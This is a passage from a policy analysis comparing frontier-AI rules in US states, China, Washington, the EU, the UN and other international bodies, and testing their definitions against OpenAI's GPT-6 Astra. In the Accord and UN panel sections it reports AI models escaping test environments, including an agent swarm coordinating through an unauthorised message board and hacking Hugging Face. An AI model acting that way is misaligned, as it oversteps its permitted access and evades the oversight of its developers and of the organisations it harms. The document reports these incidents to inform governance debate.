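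New York followed a similar course. In 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. She argued that the two states should have a common standard. The amended law drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum penalty to $3 million. Large developers will have to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and report incidents within 72 hours.

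Illinois's bill, SB 315, differs from the Californian and New York laws mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Larkfield would have to train its model three times as long to cross the compute thresholds in California and New York, and without revenue it would still be exempt from the heavier duties. A developer that the EU presumes to be building a model with systemic risk may therefore have no duties under either state's law.

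### China's filing and registration rules

China has the rule that comes closest to a licence for releasing a model. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, the provider of a public service that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A filing, or *beian*, is formally a notification in Chinese law, but in practice it works more like an application. A company applies through a provincial office of the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The office can test the service and ask for changes, and the company does not launch a public chatbot until the regulator has accepted the filing. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. Another 105 products, built on models already on file, had gone through a simpler registration with local offices.

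The security assessment follows a standard that lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, breaches of copyright and content that undermines state power. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions. When reviewers sample 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and at most 5 per cent of a set that it should answer.

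A company can prepare for such a test because it knows the pass mark. But the test would screen poorly for catastrophic risks, because a model could answer 100 of the 1,000 sampled questions unacceptably and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but one correct recipe for a pathogen could do great harm. A government framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding.

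The measures exclude companies and laboratories that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese company like Larkfield could train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under these rules. The Chinese system licenses the release of consumer services and mainly regulates the content they produce. It resembles ControlAI's application licence more than its training licence.

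China's regulator can order a company to correct or suspend a service, and can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. Fines come from other statutes. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations.

### The US order of 2 June 2026

President Trump spent the first year of his second term removing federal controls on AI, so his order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was a change of direction. It responds to models that can find and exploit software flaws much faster than people can repair them. Developers of "covered frontier models" may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Those partners get the model before the public does so that they can fix their systems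 first.

The government cannot require any of this. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) quotes the clause that rules out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under an earlier draft, the government would reportedly have requested a wait of up to 90 days. Trump withdrew that draft on 21 May over concerns that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The final order cut the maximum wait to 30 days but kept the classified review, so he seems to have objected mainly to the delay.

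The order did not define "covered frontier model". It required several agencies to create a classified set of tests within 60 days and gave the National Security Agency, which collects foreign electronic intelligence, the final decision on which models are covered. According to people briefed on the resulting framework and cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its definition covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly explain "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is secret and that officials share it with developers "as appropriate".

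The White House chose not to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that companies agreed to it at a White House meeting in August, while much of the industry did not know which models it included. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed its coverage as unresolved on 13 October. A few companies have therefore seen the term's definition, but outsiders cannot use it to tell whether a model is covered. The order lets Larkfield ask the government about its own model, but Larkfield could not work out the answer itself before renting its chips.

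Publishing the list of cyber tests could show attackers what to aim for and help developers train a model to pass, which is a reason to keep it secret. That reason doesn't explain why the government would also withhold the rules on who gets early access, or why open models are excluded. Review before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall published weights.

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) is more cautious and thinks companies could come to feel obliged to accept the review periods and the circle of trusted partners. The order names no consequence for a developer that declines, but a company that hopes for government contracts may not want to risk one. If a licence means that a company needs approval before it acts, the framework is not a licence. However, its reviewers already get the model before release,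 so a statute would only have to make their consent compulsory to turn it into one.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Three of the leading developers had disclosed by September that their models had reached outside test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, for xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

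- **Internal controls** would monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
- **An internal team** would check that those controls work and that staff correct the faults they find.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** would assess the controls independently.
- **A committee of independent directors** would receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

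The structure is similar to how listed companies check their accounts. It also resembles the company-wide auditing that Brundage and colleagues recommend, but without their "auditor of auditors" or any agreed level of assurance. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the four layers do not include a report to the government or the public.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. It does mention that laws or regulations might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

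The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

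A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so an auditor may start before knowing what to measure, as happened with New York City's law on hiring software. Still, public dates make it easy to see which companies have done nothing. The FTC can also sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a company that advertised controls it did not have might face legal as well as moral consequences.

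### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would turn several of these promises into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House with four colleagues on 23 July. Like SB 53, it would require published risk frameworks, reports on new models and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. It defines catastrophic risk using the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion.

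On audits, the bill goes well beyond California's law. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own framework. One that has spent $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. These verifiers would report to the Department of Commerce at least every six months. They would need a federal licence and could lose it if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

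So the FRONTIER Act would license the examiners instead of the models. This avoids the need for a large government staff of testers and gives each verifier a reason to be strict. But the standard that verifiers would apply is much weaker than a safety case. Protection is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is

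0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million,

so on a simple reading the model would pass if its expected benefits were worth more than $100 million. A successful commercial model could easily clear that bar. ControlAI would refuse the same model because its developer could not show that the disaster would not happen.

Registration under the bill differs from a licence because officials have no power to reject a company's plans. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement only has to identify the company, its owners and its contacts. The developer also pays a fee. The Secretary of Commerce could later suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. Breaking such an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk.

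Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but could not lower them. They would have to consider improvements in algorithms when setting the figures, even though such improvements are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The sponsors evidently worry more about regulating small companies than about leaving small models uncovered. If developers could produce a dangerous ability with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them.

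Anthropic had been circulating a different bill in Congress when Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the two, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives further details of the draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
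| Outside evaluators | Need a licence, which the government can revoke | Register, and certify their own fitness |
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal court, at the request of the Commerce Department |
| Harm that justifies stopping it | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of similar size |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
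| Standards for evaluators | Set and updated by the Commerce Department | Changed only by Congress |

The two texts set similar thresholds for harm, so the dispute is mostly about who decides and how quickly. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge who owed no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, objects that the draft does not mention the harm from not issuing one. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than under existing law.

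Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators without licences to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. His concern is reasonable when the company being examined is the customer. The draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but a lenient evaluator could still attract more clients.

Court approval protects companies against political abuse, and Hashim believes that the draft reflects Anthropic's experience as a target of the executive branch. However, approval can come too late, because a stolen model can be copied in minutes and even an urgent hearing takes longer than an official's order. A law could let the official act first and require a judge to confirm the order within days. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

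Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's writing on slowing frontier AI development, were too new to have been written as legislation. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The blocking power in Amodei's principles of 30 November is much broader than the one in the leaked text.

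Neither bill was close to becoming law in early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Why governments stopped short of licences

The Trump administration's main reason is competition. The White House's summary of the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, argues that private companies lead the world in AI and that government should work with them without stifling them. It also objects to the cost of complying with many different state laws. The bipartisan drafts in Congress respond to that second concern too. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year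 preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years.

Some in the industry consider even the milder rules too burdensome. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about "aggressive" auditing and demands for data. Auditors with access to unreleased models could leak trade secrets. To reduce this risk, the FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on site.

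Advocates of stronger rules reply that publication and audits do not stop a company from releasing a model. Anthony Aguirre welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction but told reporters that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government needed the power "to block the release" of models with unacceptable national security risks, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The incidents that led to the Accord support his argument, since they happened at companies that already published safety policies. They more strongly support controls before release, because several of the models escaped during testing.

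Transparency rules were also easier to adopt because leading developers had already written safety frameworks and published test results. Legislators could make those practices compulsory without deciding how much risk from a model is acceptable. A licensing authority has to decide that each time it approves or refuses an application. China's regulator can do so for chatbots because it has a list of 31 risks and a pass mark. No government has written an equivalent list for catastrophic risks, and the FRONTIER Act would leave much of that work to private verifiers, who would propose their own tests and ask the Commerce Department to accept them.

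## International arrangements compared with the proposals

States have set up international bodies that study AI, discuss it and compare ways of testing it. None of these bodies can inspect a developer or penalise a government. Of the kinds of institution researchers have proposed, states have made the most progress on a scientific commission and have not started on an inspectorate.

### The UN's scientific panel and its dialogue

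The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government delegates. The Secretary-General nominates them, the Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One of the two co-chairs is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

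The Panel's job is to assess existing research and publish a yearly report that informs policy without recommending any. It cannot make a company hand over data, and its mandate excludes military uses. In these respects it resembles the climate panel, but it is much smaller and has worked faster. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident only two months old. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

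The same General Assembly resolution set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the Geneva meeting. The Panel released a preliminary report with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for training and exchange, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. The network and the fund could help countries that have no frontier developer, but none of the four measures would affect how a frontier developer trains or releases a model.

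An advisory body that Guterres appointed had prepared the way for both institutions in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its members decided not to recommend an international agency with verification and enforcement powers yet, but they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more acute.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The only binding treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle, and must assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

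The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government must either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks in some other way. Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. Larkfield could therefore train its model and test it in a closed laboratory without coming under the convention.

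Parties to the convention report to a conference of the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, the United States, the UK, the EU, Canada and Japan had signed, but no signatory had ratified it.

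A human rights treaty could help someone wrongly denied a benefit by a government algorithm. It does little about the dangers that motivate most oversight proposals, because those dangers arise largely in private laboratories before release or in military programmes.

### Promises made at the AI summits

The international AI summits initially focused on severe risks. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They also backed a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Later hosts broadened the subject. The United States and the UK refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later produced voluntary commitments.

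The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed at first, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. As written, these commitments are as strict as some licensing proposals, but each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has met it, as under the EU's code of practice.

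Publishing a framework is the easiest of these promises to check. The evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies in March 2025, so about 60 per cent of the 20 signatories had published one soon after the deadline. A published framework does not show that a company follows it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google denied the accusation, and no international body could settle the dispute. California and the EU have since made parts of these promises enforceable, so the Seoul text probably had more effect as a model for legislation than as an agreement.

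### The network of testing institutes

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the UK and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI, and other countries followed. In November 2024, ten members formed an international network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China was not among them. The network's current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not include the word "safety".

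Before the network's first meeting, several institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. This matters for the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, because if two institutes measure the same model differently, a government will trust the figure that suits it.

In November 2026, six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI) signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will also publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a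 public repository, which might include test protocols and results.

The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. A company in a country without such standards therefore has nothing new to comply with. Google, Meta, xAI and the US and Chinese governments were not among the signatories, although the declaration remains open to others.

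### China's proposed organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with the city as its provisional headquarters. Chinese officials said it would promote joint innovation, help developing countries build AI capacity, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. Of the institutional models, it most resembles the partnership that widens access to AI, but it would also coordinate some regulation. The proposal did not include inspections or limits on training.

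The offer addresses the worry that countries without frontier developers have about access. It would also give China influence over the standards those countries adopt. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, for friendly countries in the AI supply chain. If both efforts grow, many governments will belong to one group or the other, and it will be harder to create a single authority with members from both.

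### September 2026 at the United Nations

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation reports, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had already issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, on 21 September. They had three requests:

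- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

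This is the closest that a large group of governments has come to endorsing the researchers' designs, and the third request goes well beyond any existing arrangement. However, the leaders asked states only to explore creating an institution, and they set no deadline. Under this wording, the institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model but could not stop the model. The leaders also did not explain who would make testing mandatory. The published list of signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa but none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

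Two days later the Council itself met. It had debated AI before. In September 2025, according to the United Nations, Britain's David Lammy told it that the only way forward was "resilience". The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject belonged before a body responsible for peace and security because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

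Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for international help. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and judging safeguards, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings. These requests were milder than OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an inspectorate, though Altman said common standards would let countries "verify compliance", according to the extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026).

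Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban may be achievable, but it would add little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited these weapons since 1975, regardless of how a state makes them. The convention has no means of verification, and negotiators gave up on creating one in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Amodei's second request, for systems that let states see what frontier models can do and check each other's commitments, is therefore more important. He also asked for common tests and a way to notify other countries of incidents that matter to global security.

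The CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic said their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies released new models in the week after the executives first called for pacing the development of frontier AI. The executives may still have been sincere, since a company can release one model safely and worry about the next.

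Bengio went further than either of them and asked for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also wanted a shared system for reporting AI incidents and a common definition of an incident (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). The OECD published such a definition in 2024, but it requires actual harm. An AI agent that escapes from a test and is caught before it damages anything is only a "hazard" under the OECD's terms, although other laboratories may need to hear about just this kind of event.

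The governments at the table disagreed about nearly everything beyond the need for care:

| Country | Position at the Security Council |
|---|---|
| France | Common rules and a global governance mechanism within the UN |
| United Kingdom | A single set of global standards, to be pursued when it leads the G20 in 2027 |
| United States | No pause and no new global governance structure |
| China | Each country free to choose its technology; no exclusive blocs; more open-source models |
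| Russia | Controls set by each state; talks between governments only, by consensus |

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States a day after Trump's speech against global regulation, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and warned against forcing other countries to take sides. He called for solidarity and for giving equal weight to development and safety, positions compatible with almost any policy. His support for open-source models is hard to reconcile with proposals that rely on withdrawing dangerous models.

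The Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) describes Russia's position, which would give any objecting government a veto and keep companies and independent scientists out of the talks. Oversight of frontier AI would then depend on officials who learn about the models mostly from the companies.

The United States and China reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal falls far short of the joint council that Scher and colleagues want the two countries to form. But unlike the leaders' statement and the Paris declaration, it involves both of the governments whose participation matters most.

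### Which functions have a counterpart

| What proposers want | Nearest international counterpart, late 2026 | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN panel; *International AI Safety Report* | A right to companies' data |
| Dialogue among all states | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Power to decide anything |
| Common tests | Network of institutes; Paris declaration | China's membership; a right to test |
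| Incident reporting | US-China deal; promises in the leaders' statement | A shared definition and a worldwide system |
| Wider access to AI | UN fund and training network; China's proposal | Guaranteed supplies of chips |
| Binding safety standards | None for frontier models | |
| Review of national regulators | None | |
| Inspection of developers and data centres | None | |
| Power to stop a training run or a release | None | |
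| Sanctions | None | |

A government can take part in the functions in the top half without giving anything up, but those in the bottom half would at some point require it to accept a decision it disliked. Technical difficulty explains part of the gap, since nobody can yet verify limits on computing power without intrusive access. It does not explain all of the gap, because the reviews of national regulators that Trager and colleagues propose need no new technology.

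The Security Council could in principle fill some of the gaps between existing arrangements and the proposals without a treaty. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to pass and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. A similar resolution could require every country to license its frontier developers. It would need nine votes and no veto, and the American and Russian statements in September make a veto almost certain for now.

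### How the texts define AI and treat military uses

International drafters have mostly avoided the problem of definition. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which its member states adopted in 2021, explicitly declines to give a single definition because any definition would have to change with the technology. That is reasonable for an advisory text.

| Text | What it means by AI | Military uses |
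|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | The OECD's wording of 2023, almost unchanged | National defence excluded; national security exempt |
| UN panel and dialogue | No definition | Excluded |
| Bletchley declaration | Frontier AI: models that match or exceed "today's most advanced", and some narrow AI | Not mentioned |
| Seoul commitments | Frontier AI: general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Not mentioned |
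| Leaders' statement, September 2026 | "Frontier AI models", undefined | Not excluded; use must follow international law |

The Bletchley and Seoul texts define frontier AI by comparison with other models, which avoids setting a numerical threshold. If "today" in the Bletchley text means November 2023, the definition now covers many cheap models that anyone can download. If the comparison is instead updated as models improve, a model can stop being frontier AI because a competitor has released a better one, even though it is as dangerous as before. This ambiguity has caused little trouble so far because neither text imposes a legal duty.

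The exclusion of military uses is more serious. A government could accept every recommendation of the Panel and still train its most dangerous model in a defence laboratory. Other UN talks cover military AI. Non-binding General Assembly resolutions stress that international law applies to it, and a group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons under a 1980 convention on conventional arms. On 24 November 2026 the Security Council discussed AI and drones in war, and Guterres told its members that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Those talks mostly concern who decides to fire a weapon. A general-purpose model that a defence ministry trains for planning or cyber operations can be left out of both the civilian and the military talks.

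### First steps or a substitute for action

Hickok and colleagues at the Center for AI and Digital Policy want the next Secretary-General to build on the UN's frameworks, and they point out that the advisory body's report led to institutions within two years. The Center on International Cooperation suggests more tentatively that the coalitions, the US-China deal and the UN's universal processes might eventually converge. On this view, governments have to agree on facts and vocabulary before they can agree on limits.

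Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the speeches in September but considers coordination and capacity-building far too little. In *Statement* (2026), he asks every country to require licences before development and before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that break basic safety rules from its market. None of these measures requires a treaty. A country without a frontier developer cannot stop a training run in California, but it can keep the product out of its market. Its own businesses would then lose the product, so a small country acting alone would probably hurt itself more than the developer.

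Past negotiations support both views. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that provided for research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding limits and restricted trade with countries that did not join. By contrast, governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the conventional arms treaty in 2014. In September 2026 ministers at a forum in New York were still asking for treaty negotiations to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute, which co-sponsored the forum.

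The ozone talks had two advantages that talks on AI lack. Chemists could measure the damage and name the substances that caused it, and the United States, the largest producer of those substances, wanted an agreement. The United States is also the largest producer of AI, but it voted against even the scientific panel.

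## How an unclear definition affects scope and enforcement

Applying the definitions in laws, bills and treaty drafts to one real model shows which of their differences matter. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be AGI.

### One model under nine tests

Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a video OpenAI showed reporters in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while booking a tennis court. OpenAI says that Astra can lay out a printed circuit board and draft a tax return, and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Astra is the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human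 guidance.

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, in its largest run up to that time. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations after

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Training a frontier model usually takes longer than that, and newer chips are faster, so Astra almost certainly passed the threshold. Each rule in the table is treated as if it had been in force when OpenAI trained and released the model.

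| Test | Does it cover Astra? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| US statutory definition of AI | Yes | Astra makes recommendations and decisions towards goals that people set |
| Sanders-Casar summary: matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Arguable, probably yes | It does many kinds of office and technical work, but its reliability in real jobs is uncertain |
| Sanders-Casar bill: exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Arguable | The answer depends on which people, and on how someone counts the domains |
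| Sanders-Casar bill: precursor traits | Probably yes | Hacking ability is one of the listed traits |
| Sanders-Casar bill: pause on advanced AI | Yes | Training took more than 10^25 operations |
| Harm tests in the Sanders-Casar bill, Alex Sobel's UK bill and the draft treaty | Arguable, probably no | Nobody has shown that Astra could destroy or disempower humanity, and nobody can rule out every route |
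| Draft treaty: presumption from unauthorised training | Yes | At the same speed, the run would pass 10^24 operations in about seven hours |
| EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk | Yes, though OpenAI could contest it | Training took more than 10^25 operations |
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly | Training took more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million |

The tests that count operations or describe software broadly are quick to apply. The tests based on harm or on comparison with people are open to dispute, and they are the ones that could lead to a prison sentence under the Sanders-Casar bill.

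A benchmark would not necessarily settle the argument over definition. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reports that the ARC Prize organisation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's puzzle test, which the organisation runs. It used two different harnesses, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisation's own harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's. The organisation also revised five of its metrics after the launch.

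Under a law banning models that scored above 80 per cent, the same weights would have been legal with one harness and illegal with the other. Legislators could name a harness in the statute, but users can write a better one after release. The higher score is the better guide for a rule about danger because it is closer to what a determined user could achieve.

### Covering too much

The Sanders-Casar bill, as quoted in Reason, defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and the ban extends to use inside a company.

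One listed trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable. The answer also depends on what the drafters want to measure. Suppose programming takes half of a laboratory's research time, and AI makes programming ten times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

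1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8.

A prosecutor could cite the tenfold gain in programming, and the laboratory could answer that its research overall had not even doubled in speed. Deciding whether a model can "automate" research does not require calculating a speedup. In their own press release, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers.

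A bank that used Astra only to check contracts would therefore be deploying a system with forbidden traits. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so the bank could face them if it knew of the risk and carried on, and its lawyers could hardly tell it that there was no risk. No government would prosecute every bank, so officials would choose whom to charge, and they could use that choice against a company the government disliked.

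Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The term appears only once in the larger bill, which does not define it. A narrower bill could forbid something that inspectors can observe, such as letting an AI system start a training run for its successor without a person's approval. This rule would not affect the bank, but a laboratory could comply by having an employee approve whatever the AI proposed.

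### Covering too little

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after deciding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the critical level. Astra therefore existed for some time, with abilities that worried its makers, before anyone outside the company could buy it. The European Commission can legally evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Greg Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes, but that review was voluntary.

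Both versions that OpenAI released block the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI could argue that a law based on what a product can do does not cover these versions. But the weights may still contain those abilities, and a thief could use the weights without the block. A law meant to prevent theft or misuse by insiders therefore has to cover the underlying model, while a consumer protection law can reasonably apply to the product.

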